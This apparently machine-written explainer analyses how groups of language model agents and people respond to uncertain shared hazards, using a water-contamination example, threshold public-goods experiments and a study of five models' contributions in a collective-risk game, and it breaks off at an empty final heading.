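# How groups of language model agents respond to a poorly understood shared danger when their interests differ

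## The situation and the four ways a group can go wrong

A language model agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) reads a situation and chooses actions, often over many rounds. People and organisations increasingly let these agents act for them in situations where several parties' choices determine a shared outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources as examples. Sometimes the parties face a shared hazard, which is a possible event that would harm every member of the group, though not always equally. Groups of people have always had trouble with shared hazards, because those who provide protection use their own resources to benefit everyone. A poorly understood hazard is harder still, because the group must also decide how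 much to find out and whose resources to use.

### An unexplained reading

Suppose six organisations draw water from the same main: a hospital, a school, a hotel, a brewery, a laundry and a housing association. Each has a language model agent that monitors its meters, exchanges messages with the other five agents and can spend its organisation's money. A sensor on the main then gives a reading nobody can explain. The sensor may be faulty, or the water may be contaminated.

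The agents can close the main, order a laboratory test, or wait. Closing the main stops the brewery's production but only annoys the housing association. Whoever orders a test pays for it, and all six agents learn the result. Waiting does no harm if the sensor is faulty, but if it is working, the hospital's patients suffer first and most severely.

A faction is one or more agents that share a principal (the person or organisation an agent works for) or a payoff that differs from the payoffs of others in the group. The six agents here could form six factions, or fewer, because the hotel and the brewery both lose customers at the first public warning and might act as one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate.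 The six agents could fail in either way, since they all want clean water but disagree about who should pay for it. Hammond and colleagues also point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. For example, an agent that serves the brewery faithfully has a reason to resist closing the main.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the incentives. Left alone, a real contaminant would cost the six organisations $600,000 in total. Closing the main costs $120,000 and stops the harm. A conclusive test costs $24,000 and takes a day, during which a real contaminant does a tenth of its damage. For now, the example assumes that the chance of contamination is 30 percent, that the organisations share the harm and the cost of closure equally, and that they have agreed to close the main only after a positive test.

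If no agent orders the test, each organisation expects to lose 30 percent of $100,000, or $30,000. An agent that orders it alone pays $24,000 and faces a 30 percent chance of paying $30,000 more (its $20,000 share of the closure and $10,000 for the day's harm), for an expected loss of $33,000. So no agent orders the test. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The group expects to lose $180,000, compared with $78,000 if an agent had ordered the test.

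No agent here is stupid or malicious. The equilibrium depends on how the potential loss is divided. If the hospital stood to lose $250,000 of the $600,000, its agent would do better to order the test for the hospital's own sake, and the other five would see the result for free.

### What the agents do not know

A similar situation arose in Sydney in 1998, among people rather than agents. Tests of the city's drinking water found two parasites, *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia*. Sydney Water, a state-owned corporation, supplied the water and owned the laboratory that tested it. A private company, Australian Water Services, ran the main filtration plant, at Prospect. The state health department, NSW Health, had to protect the public. The three organisations faced four unknowns.

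One question was whether the hazard was real. The first suspicion was that flushing had shaken dead organisms loose from the pipe lining. Australian Water Services, whose plant was under suspicion, argued that the laboratory had misidentified what it saw and that some of it may have been algae. In *Fifth Report Final Report Volume 2*, the official inquiry's concluding report, McClellan (1998) accepted that the parasites were there but could not verify the laboratory's counts.

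Nobody knew how dangerous the contamination was, either. Scientists had not agreed on the minimum level at which the parasites become harmful, according to the health department's account, *The Sydney Water Incident* (1998). A NSW Parliament paper compares Sydney with Milwaukee, where contamination in 1993 made over 400,000 people sick and killed 104. Sydney had no increase in disease from the same organisms.

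Officials also did not know how much effort would avert the harm. Experts disagreed about how well filtration removes the parasites, and officials had to guess how much of the city to warn. The total effort needed to avert a hazard is called the threshold. A group that does not know the threshold can waste money by falling just short of it as easily as by overshooting it.

The last unknown was what the others would do. On the evening of 29 July, NSW Health issued a warning for the whole area that the Prospect plant served. According to McClellan's *Second Interim Report* (1998), Sydney Water tried to stop that warning and issued its own, which covered a smaller area and didn't mention *Cryptosporidium*, so the public received both warnings.

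These unknowns should be kept separate because they call for different remedies. A laboratory test can show whether the water is contaminated, and a binding promise from the brewery can settle what it intends to do, but neither resolves the other unknown. An experimenter who varies everything at once will not learn which unknown stopped the group from acting.

Any of the four may involve risk, where the probabilities are known, or ambiguity, where they are unknown. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates the distinction with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. The six agents face risk when a sensor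 has a known rate of false alarms, and ambiguity when they get a reading unlike any before it.

### Four failures and one yardstick

To say that a group failed, an observer needs a standard for what it should have done. The planner benchmark is what a single decision-maker would do with all the group's evidence and the aim of maximising the group's total payoff. The table gives the group's expected cost in the water case, in thousands of dollars, under three sets of circumstances. The planner chooses the option with the lowest cost in each row.

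| Chance of contamination, and harm done during one day's delay if it is real | Do nothing | Test, then close if positive | Close now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent; 60 | 6 | 25.8 | 120 |
| 30 percent; 60 | 180 | 78 | 120 |
| 30 percent; 300 | 180 | 150 | 120 |

Free-riding is leaving others to pay for protection or information from which one also benefits. It harms the group when total effort falls below what the planner would choose. In the second row, the planner orders the test, but if each of the six agents waits for another to order it, nobody does. If the hospital pays for the test and the other five use the result, those five are also free-riding, but the group has done what the planner would have done, so the complaint is about fairness.

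Stalling means putting off a decision or response, whether or not the delay is justified. In the first row, for example, an agent that stalls until the next scheduled reading is doing the right thing.

Escalation means moving to stronger, costlier or less reversible action, against the hazard or against another party. It is a mistake when the group takes stronger action than the evidence so far supports. In the first row, for example, closing the main would cost $120,000 to avoid an expected loss of $6,000. Allgeier and Magnuson, of the US Environmental Protection Agency, note in *Responding to Threats and Incidents of Intentional Drinking Water Contamination* (2004) that the vast majority of warnings come from harmless activity. They recommend that utilities respond in stages as the evidence strengthens. While contamination is "possible", a utility might isolate one storage tank, which the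 public may never notice. It can order people not to drink the water once other evidence makes the threat "credible", and it should save the full response until the threat is "confirmed".

One party can also escalate against another. For example, the brewery's agent might threaten to sue the hospital if the hospital's agent publishes the reading. The benchmark is a single planner, who has nobody to threaten, so any resources the factions use to fight each other count as a loss unless the threat leads to a better action that the group would otherwise have missed.

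Over-exploration is continuing to investigate after further evidence is worth less than it costs. In the third row, a fast contaminant does half its damage in a day, so the test that was the best choice in the second row now costs the group $30,000 more than closing the main at once. A group can also over-explore and free-ride together. Six agents who distrust one another's laboratories might each buy a test of the same water, for $144,000 in all, and then decline to pay for a closure that costs $120,000.

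This arithmetic assumes a known chance of contamination. With the slower contaminant, the planner switches from waiting to testing when the chance passes about 6 percent. If the chemists can say only that it is between 1 and 30 percent, sensible planners may disagree. One might take a best guess of 4 percent and wait, while another gives extra weight to the high end of the range and orders the test. Ellsberg thought many people act like the second planner, treating the worst outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. So the benchmark has to include a rule for handling unknown probabilities, and it is hard to fault a group for following a different rule that is just as defensible.

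### The same silence

Suppose the reading comes in and none of the six agents does anything for a whole day. In the first row, this is prudent caution, which means waiting or holding back from a burdensome response when the planner benchmark would do the same. In the other two rows, it is collective paralysis, which means inaction that continues after the planner benchmark would have acted. The cases differ in how strong the evidence is and how much harm a day's delay would do, but the agents' messages could be identical in all three because the agents need not mention either.

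The public in Sydney received no warning on Saturday 25 July or Sunday 26 July, but only the failure to warn on Sunday was a fault, because the evidence had changed overnight. McClellan judged the response between 21 and 25 July appropriate, since Sydney Water and NSW Health had followed procedures agreed beforehand. On the Sunday, Sydney Water learned of extremely high readings in part of the system and alerted NSW Health, but "there was no effective response".

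Such questions should be settled by what was known at the time, not by how things turned out. The first boil-water alert covered about 3 million people, and *The Sydney Water Incident* found no measurable increase in disease, even though many residents had kept drinking unboiled water. McClellan still held that the alerts were appropriate, given what the same parasites had done elsewhere. The planner benchmark likewise gives the planner only the evidence available at the time.

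The planner does, however, have everybody's evidence, so a group can go wrong even when every member behaves sensibly. Suppose the chance of contamination is 1 percent before any reading, and each of the six agents sees a slightly odd figure on its own meter that is twice as likely if the water is contaminated. From that figure alone, each agent should put the chance at about 2 percent and wait. If the six figures are independent, the planner, which sees them all, should multiply the odds by 64 and put the chance at about 39 percent. The group is paralysed although each agent has good reason to wait. On 29 July Sydney Water had results suggesting that contamination might extend to the whole Prospect system, but for some hours NSW Health's officials did not know of them.

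Scoring these cases across many runs of an experiment is a separate problem, and it requires a test environment whose designer knows the true state of the water.

### Where evidence could come from

Several kinds of experiment with language model agents each resemble part of the water case, but researchers have not tested the full case.

The oldest kind of study uses people. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) ran a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a pool over several rounds and may lose what they kept if the pool misses a target. Some groups knew the target, some knew only the odds of each possible target, and some did not know even the odds. Games like this put real money at stake and let experimenters control whether players face risk (known odds) or ambiguity (unknown odds).

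Language models can play these games too. Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play a collective-risk game, and calculated its Nash equilibria and the best outcome for the group so that readers can compare the models' play with either. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers a similar game, a public goods game, and a game about a shared stock that players can use up. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the agents contribute towards a hidden threshold and cannot exchange messages, but reaching the threshold earns them a gain instead of averting a disaster.

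Crisis simulations have looser rules and more detail. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefing material and list of options as groups of students who played governments and other organisations. The scenarios included a dispute over Greenland and a wildfire in the United States. Such a study can show whether models choose as students do, but it is much harder to judge whether either chose well, because nobody can write down the payoffs needed to compute a planner's answer to the Greenland dispute.

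*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a team task in which an agent reduces its own payoff by getting information that another agent needs. The paper separately measures whether the first agent gets the information, whether it passes it on, whether the second agent uses it, and how well the team does.

Most of these designs isolate one part of the situation, which makes them easier to interpret. But a player in the game that Huynh and colleagues used already knows that the hazard is real, how likely it is, what it would destroy and how much the group must pay to stop it. Apart from chance, the player is uncertain only about the other five players. The hidden-threshold game adds uncertainty about the effort required but gives the agents no way to pay for a better estimate. In the team task, information has a price, but the agents are working towards a team result and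 have no common disaster to prevent.

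## How an uncertain threshold weakens the incentive to contribute

The collective-risk game lets experimenters study free-riding with a known threshold and then see what changes when they hide it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008) introduced the game, and several later experiments used the same numbers. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they stand to lose most of what they have left, and nobody gets their contributions back. A fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

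### A known target

Let w be a player's starting money, c the amount that player pays over the ten rounds, and F the probability that the pool is large enough. If the pool is too small, each player keeps only a fraction d of what remains. A player's expected payoff is then:

(w − c) × [F + d × (1 − F)]

With a known target of 120, F is 0 for any smaller pool and 1 from 120 upwards. Suppose the loss is 90 percent, so that d is 0.1, and the other five players have paid 100 between them. A player who pays the missing 20 keeps 20, while one who pays nothing keeps a tenth of 40, which is 4. Paying the missing amount is at least as good as paying nothing as long as that amount is no more than 36. So every split of the 120 in which nobody pays more than 36 is a Nash equilibrium.

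Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium. If the other five pay nothing, one player with 40 units cannot reach the target of 120 alone, so anything that player pays is wasted. But the group keeps 120 units when it hits the target and 24 when nobody pays, so all six prefer the equilibrium in which they hit it.

Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group if the 120 units left over are more than 240d, which means that d must be below one half. The same condition applies to a player who is asked for exactly a fair share. Each player's interest therefore matches the group's when the target is known and the players split it equally. They still face a coordination problem, in which each player has to trust that the others will contribute too.

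Milinski and colleagues varied the probability that a group would lose everything if it missed the target, setting it at 90, 50 or 10 percent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, reports that most of the original groups missed the target and that only about half succeeded even at 90 percent. At a 10 percent risk, a player who pays nothing expects to keep 36 units and one who pays a fair share keeps 20, so under the planner benchmark the group should let the pool fail. At 50 percent the two choices tie, so only the groups facing a 90 percent risk clearly should have paid. Contributions rose with the risk, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups fell short by only a small margin.

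### A target drawn from a bag

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), some groups played for a target that nobody would know until the game was over. It was equally likely to be any multiple of 20 from 0 to 240, so the average was still 120. A group that missed the target was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money.

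Suppose the other five players have contributed 80 units between them. If the sixth contributes 20, the pool holds 100, which is enough in 6 cases out of 13, and the sixth player expects to keep about 10.3 of their remaining 20 units. If the sixth contributes nothing, the pool holds 80, which is enough in 5 cases out of 13, and the player expects to keep about 17.8 of the original 40. The sixth player therefore does better by contributing nothing, even though contributing 20 would raise the group's expected total from about 71.4 to 72.2. The other five would gain 8.3 between them, while the sixth would lose 7.5.

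The table repeats this calculation for larger and smaller pools. The last column gives the most that a player would pay to keep the pool from dropping by 20.

| Pool | Chance it is enough | Group expects to keep | Equal share | Most a player would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 40.6 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 15% | 52.5 | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| 40 | 23% | 61.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 60 | 31% | 67.8 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
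| 80 | 38% | 71.4 | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 46% | 72.2 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| 120 | 54% | 70.2 | 20.0 | 4.7 |

A pool can be an equilibrium only if the players can fill it without anyone contributing more than the amount in the last column. They can do this for 20 and 40, but a pool of 60 would need an average of 10 per player, and nobody would contribute more than 7.3. So the equilibria are 0, 20 and 40, as Dannenberg and colleagues found, while the planner would choose 100.

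Hiding the target makes the risk fall gradually as contributions rise, instead of all at once when the target is met. With a known target, the contribution that reaches it saves everything the player has left. With 13 possible targets, contributing 20 units raises a player's chance of keeping what is left by about 7 percentage points, and the other five players get the same increase without contributing any more themselves. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses risk that falls with contributions along any curve, and concludes that the curve's shape can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible.

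This analysis treats the ten rounds as one decision, so it misses how the incentive to contribute can change by the final round. The 2011 version of the study listed every possible target up to 120 as an equilibrium, because Dannenberg and colleagues had checked only whether a player would gain by skipping that round. By then each player has spent 18 units, and a last payment of 2 completes a whole step. Paying leaves the player with an expected 11.7, compared with 11.3 for skipping. A group that has got close to 120 therefore has a reason to finish, although selfish players would not have aimed for 120 at the start.

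The third column of the table shows that the group's expected payoff hardly changes between 60 and 120, so a group that stops at 60 gives up only 6 percent of what the planner could get. A group can therefore score poorly on the share of targets it would have hit and still have an expected payoff close to the planner's.

### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effects of uncertainty about the damage and uncertainty about the threshold separately, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost additional money. The groups made non-binding announcements and then bought chips in a single round.

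Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Eight of them averted the disaster, and in each of the two that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten averted the disaster. The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and half of these were also unsure about the loss. Disaster was certain for 16 of the 20. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80 and 93 percent. A spinning wheel then determined the outcome, and all four suffered the disaster.

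The difference comes from the prices of the chips. A fair share of a 150-chip threshold costs €6, which is less than even the smallest possible loss, so uncertainty about the loss gives nobody a reason to hold back. When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, but by then the group has used up its cheap chips and the next one costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the planner would buy all 200 and remove the danger entirely. Unlike in the six-player game, the groups therefore failed to do what was best for them collectively.

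Two other studies suggest that danger by itself, as opposed to doubt about the threshold, does not discourage people from contributing. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) added a risk to the players' money that their contributions could not affect. Theory predicted that this background risk would make groups reach their target less often, but it did not systematically lower their success. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) reports the result stated in its title.

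In the chip game, we can calculate exactly how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span R chips, each chip within that span is worth €15/R + €0.05 to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if R is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested values of R above and below this limit with 500 students, again in groups of ten and always with an average threshold of 150.

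| Possible thresholds | Value of a chip to its buyer | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | – | 8 averted the disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 averted it for certain; 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none averted it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none averted it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 1 group had a 7% chance | 18% |

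Moving each end of the range by five chips was enough to take groups from frequent success to none. The figure of 15.8 depends on the payoffs in this game, so it is not a constant of human behaviour. The condition behind it should carry over to other settings. A contributor compares what they give up by adding one more unit of effort with the private value of the small reduction in risk it brings.

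People bought more chips than the theory predicts for selfish players, who would buy nothing once the range was too wide. The prospect of a disaster made people give more in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), where groups with a threshold between 100 and 200 bought 77 chips on average, compared with 49 in groups with no threshold. But most people bought only their ten cheap chips or none, and in nine groups out of ten the extra chips did not make the disaster less likely. Some of the giving was wasteful, because an expensive chip costs €1 and returns only €0.50 to the group if the group ends below 100.

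All three papers give the same figures for the known threshold and for the range from 100 to 200, which suggests that they describe the same groups for those two conditions. If so, the collapse at 100 to 200 is one result reported three times.

### When nobody knows the odds

The players in the chip game knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but people rarely know the odds for real hazards. Dannenberg and colleagues compared known and unknown odds in the six-player game, with 300 students in 50 groups, ten groups per treatment. One set of groups had a known target of 120. Two sets faced risk, meaning that they knew the odds of each target. For one of these, all 13 targets were equally likely, and for the other, targets near 120 were more likely than targets near the ends of the range (a triangular distribution). The last two sets faced ambiguity, meaning that they did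 not know the odds.

If experimenters pick the odds in secret, they know something the players do not. To create real ambiguity, Dannenberg and colleagues designed two ambiguous treatments in which nobody knew the odds. In one, they sent a randomly chosen participant to another room to spread 52 balls over a blank grid in any pattern. The participant did not know what the pattern was for. During the game, the other players knew about this procedure, but neither they nor the experimenters had seen the grid. Afterwards, the experimenters filled a bag with balls to match the grid, and a volunteer drew one to set the target. In the other treatment, each of the 12 people in the session privately chose one of 13 colours, which each stood for a target, and every choice added a ball to a bag that already held a triangular mix.

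The experimenters kept themselves ignorant for two reasons. Earlier research had found that people react differently to unknown odds when they think somebody else has better information. And nobody has better information about a natural tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

| What players knew about the target | Mean pool | Lowest and highest | Groups reaching 80 | Reaching 100 | Reaching 120 |
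|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was 120 | 121.2 | 120–126 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Triangular odds | 99.4 | 78–140 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal odds | 101.4 | 58–122 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Triangular odds, altered by the players' choices | 84.0 | 36–120 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing about the odds | 83.0 | 26–118 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Every kind of uncertainty lowered contributions by a statistically significant amount compared with the known target, but the lower contributions were not always a mistake. With equal odds, the groups contributed 101 on average, close to the 100 that the planner would put in. With triangular odds, the planner would still put in 120, and the groups fell about 20 units short. The two treatments look equally bad when judged by the share of groups that reached 120.

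The evidence that ambiguity is worse than risk is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The average pool was 15 to 18 units smaller under ambiguity, but with ten groups in each treatment, none of the four direct comparisons between a risky and an ambiguous treatment is significant at the 5 percent level. The change in spread between groups may be more striking. When players knew nothing about the odds, one group contributed 26 units and another contributed 118. The planner's contribution would depend on its rule for unknown odds. A planner who treated all 13 targets as equally likely would see little wrong with a pool of 83, but would expect the group that contributed 26 to keep only about 51 units instead of 72.

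### Proposals, pledges and payments

In most of these experiments, the players could make non-binding statements of their intentions before they paid. They could propose a total for the group, and in some experiments each player could also pledge an amount.

When people knew the threshold, they broadly did what they had said. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 study, these groups proposed 152 chips on average, pledged 147 and bought 151. When the threshold was uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200, groups proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77. Even the proposals fell short of the 200 that would have been best for the group. Answers to a questionnaire suggest this was because players used their proposals to encourage others and thought a figure below 200 was more believable.

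The six-player game showed the same gap between proposals and contributions. Players proposed totals of about 120 whether or not they knew the target, so they seem to have started with similar plans. But Dannenberg and colleagues found that only one of the 40 groups facing uncertainty collected as much as it had proposed.

When players knew nothing about the odds, a group's first-round payments predicted its later payments better than its first proposal did. The correlation with later payments was 0.78 for first-round payments and 0.24 for first proposals, which is weak and could easily be chance. The group that ended with 26 units had paid 6 in the first round, and the one that ended with 118 had paid 14. The slower group could easily have made up that 8-unit difference over the next nine rounds, but it didn't.

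Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early payments act as credible commitments that persuade others to keep paying. Players' questionnaire answers support this. Only 3 percent of players with a known target said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 25 percent with equal odds and 40 percent with unknown odds. But early and later payments could also be correlated because generous groups pay more in every round. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment in which the researchers set the first-round payments.

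### Warnings that arrive halfway

If doubt about the threshold reduces contributions, better information should restore them, but the chip game did not test this because each group faced the same degree of doubt throughout. A real warning usually reaches a group that has been uncertain for some time and whose members may already be disappointed in one another.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in 40 groups. They played the six-player game with dollars, and the target could be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, an unexpected message narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 for ten groups, and to between $108 and $132 for another ten.

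Groups that received the wide warning paid $109 on average, compared with $101 for groups that received no warning, and their payments in the second half of the game were not significantly higher. The narrow warning raised the average to $124, about what groups paid when they knew the target from the start, and clearly increased payments in the second half. The average chance of averting the loss was 90 percent with a known target, 42 percent with no warning, 38 percent after the wide warning and 61 percent after the narrow one. With ten groups per treatment, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance.

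Groups with no warning did almost as well, on average, as a planner would have done. Their 42 percent is close to the planner benchmark for the same game, which is to pay $106.67 and accept a 44 percent chance of success. They also contributed far more than the selfish equilibrium, which is a total of $11.42. In the chip game, by contrast, groups in the widest range had almost no chance of success. Hurlstone and colleagues infer from this difference that uncertainty does less harm when people play over many rounds. Some of the difference must come from the payoffs, since even a small pool reduces the risk in the six-player game, while the first 100 chips do not reduce it in the chip game.

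The groups that had the narrow warning did worse by this standard, although they had better odds. A pool of $132, or $22 each, would have made them completely safe and left the group with $108. A pool of $120 gave them about an even chance of being safe and an expected total of under $70. Only two groups in ten reached $132. Most groups kept a substantial risk of losing nearly everything when another $2 from each player would have removed it. But each player had an incentive to pay slightly less. If the other five pay $22 each, a player who pays $20 expects to keep about $18.50 instead of a certain $18, and costs the other five more than $6 between them.

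A warning may also reveal that the target is higher than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people in 150 groups of five, gave some groups such a warning halfway through. These groups had been aiming for something between 50 and 150 tokens, and now learned that they needed between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They contributed much more in the remaining rounds, but only 28 percent of groups with the less precise warning and 36 percent of those with the more precise one reached 150. Groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning reached 150 about as often, in 28 percent of cases.

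The follow-up also shows that groups can fail even when they know the target. All 25 groups with a certain target of 100 succeeded, but only 64 percent did when it was 150. The arithmetic from the first example helps explain the difference. With a target of 100, a player who contributes a fair share of 20 tokens keeps 20 if the group succeeds, compared with 4 if the player contributes nothing and the group fails. With a target of 150, the fair share is 30, so success leaves the player with only 10. Contributing the fair share is still an equilibrium, but a player has much less to gain from trusting four strangers.

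### When uncertainty raises contributions

Uncertainty about a threshold does not always reduce contributions. *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (McBride, 2006) proves that, for a large class of probability distributions, more uncertainty raises equilibrium contributions if the public good is valuable enough.

In an invented example, each member of a group can pay 10 or nothing, and protection requires four payers. If protection is worth more than 10 to each member, exactly four members paying is an equilibrium, and a fifth payment would be wasted. Now suppose that the number of payers required is three, four or five, with equal odds. If three, four or five members pay, each payer has a one-in-three chance of being decisive. If protection is worth 24 to each member, that chance is worth 8, which is less than the payment of 10, so nobody pays. If protection is worth 36, the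 chance is worth 12, and five members pay instead of four.

The value of protection has to be high compared with the cost of contributing, and the uncertainty about the threshold must not be too wide. If the number required could be anything from two to six, a contribution would matter only one time in five, and even a value of 36 would not be enough. Nitzan and Romano (1990) similarly show in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* that with enough uncertainty about the cost, every equilibrium provides too little.

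The condition is harder to meet in the collective-risk game, because protection is worth less to players the more they have contributed. A player with 40 units left stands to lose 36, while a player with 20 left stands to lose 18. The range of possible targets is also wide, with thirteen equally likely values. McBride's result is therefore compatible with the fall in contributions.

Experiments give this view some support. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) found in a laboratory test that uncertainty reduced cooperation when the good was worth relatively little and could increase it when the good was worth more. In the follow-up by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups with a target between 50 and 150 paid about as much as groups with a certain target of 100. Although uncertainty gave each player a reason to pay less, the planner would have paid 119 tokens in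 the uncertain case rather than 100, because the extra 19 reduce the risk of missing a target above 100.

The effect also depends on how individual efforts combine. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares games in which contributions add up with weakest-link games, where the smallest contribution decides the outcome for everyone. Uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions when they added up, which conflicts with most of the experiments above, but it was particularly harmful in the weakest-link games. Contributions add up when six organisations share the cost of a laboratory test, since one can pay what another will not. It would be a weakest-link game if each had to shut its own valve to keep a contaminant from spreading, because an agent that left its valve open, doubting that the effort would be enough, could undo the work of the other five.

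## Whether language model agents free-ride or contribute by habit

In the human experiments, people contributed more when the danger was greater and less when they did not know how much was needed, so their contributions depended, though imperfectly, on what contributing would achieve. A language model agent that contributes its fair share might be responding to the same things, or it might contribute a fair share whenever a prompt mentions a group and a target, regardless of the stakes. The group reaches its target in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from a high success rate. The difference matters to a principal because an agent with a fixed habit will also contribute to averting dangers that are not worth averting.

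### The same payment at every level of risk

Huynh and colleagues varied the risk to see whether payments changed with it. Their game has the same rules as the one Milinski and colleagues ran with people, but it covers eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100 percent, instead of three. As before, the planner would pay nothing when the risk is below 50 percent and exactly 120 when it is above.

The study tested one model from each of five companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google), GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) and Grok 4.20 (xAI). These models were chosen because someone might plausibly use them to run many agents at once. In every round, each agent received the rules and everyone's earlier payments, then chose how much to pay. Agents could not send messages, and their prompts did not include a persona (a description of who the agent is and what it cares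 about).

The study covers 3,950 games. In 550 of them, the agents played the basic version in self-play, meaning every player was a copy of the same model. The table shows the average amount each agent paid over ten rounds at three of the eleven risk levels, and the results over all eleven.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at 10% risk | Paid at 90% risk | Games reaching 120 | Share of best possible payoff lost |
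|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Planner benchmark | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | – |

Four of the models paid about a fair share at every risk level above zero. Grok paid far more, but its payments did not rise steadily with the risk either.

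Caution could explain the payments at low risk. Suppose a player values an amount of money w at w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how much the player dislikes gambles, with 0 meaning not at all. Paying a fair share and reaching the target leaves 20 for certain. Paying nothing leaves 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk. The player prefers the certain 20 if γ is at least 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)). At a 10 percent risk this threshold is 0.85, which is a strong but coherent aversion to risk.

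All 240 agents running on Claude Haiku, Gemini, Qwen or Grok contributed something even at zero risk. Caution cannot explain this, because even a cautious player does better with a certain 40 than a certain 20. Concern for the others cannot explain it either, since they face no danger. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and a full share at 10 percent, so its contributions depended on whether there was any danger but not on how large the danger was.

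### Three ways to lose money

Across all five models, the groups lost 42 percent of what they could have kept. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna lost most of theirs when the risk was low by paying for protection that cost more than it was worth.

Grok's groups lost money by paying too much. On average, their pool reached the 120 units needed for safety before the end of the seventh round, and each agent then paid in another 13 units.

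Qwen's groups lost about half of theirs by missing the target when it was worth reaching. In the first nine rounds, 99 percent of Qwen's decisions were to pay 2, which usually brought the pool to 108. In the last round, 95 percent of its agents paid nothing. All 110 groups would have reached the target if each agent had repeated its previous payment, but only two reached it. Across all the models, all 121 self-play games that missed the target at a positive risk had been on schedule after round nine.

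A group that contributes most of the target but misses it does worse than one that contributes nothing. At 70 percent risk, agents that contribute nothing can expect to keep 12 units each. Qwen's agents could expect to keep about 6.4 and Grok's about 5.8, even though Grok's groups reached the target every time.

The round number seems to predict Qwen's last-round dropout better than the state of the pool does. Dropping out could be strategic if Qwen expects the other five agents to stop contributing, because no single player can add the missing 12 units and its own 2 would be wasted. But Qwen also contributed nothing in the last round of 47 of 50 games with five scripted partners who had contributed 2 units in every round. It dropped out as often when its contribution was needed as when the others' contributions would have been enough.

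### Stating the agent's goal

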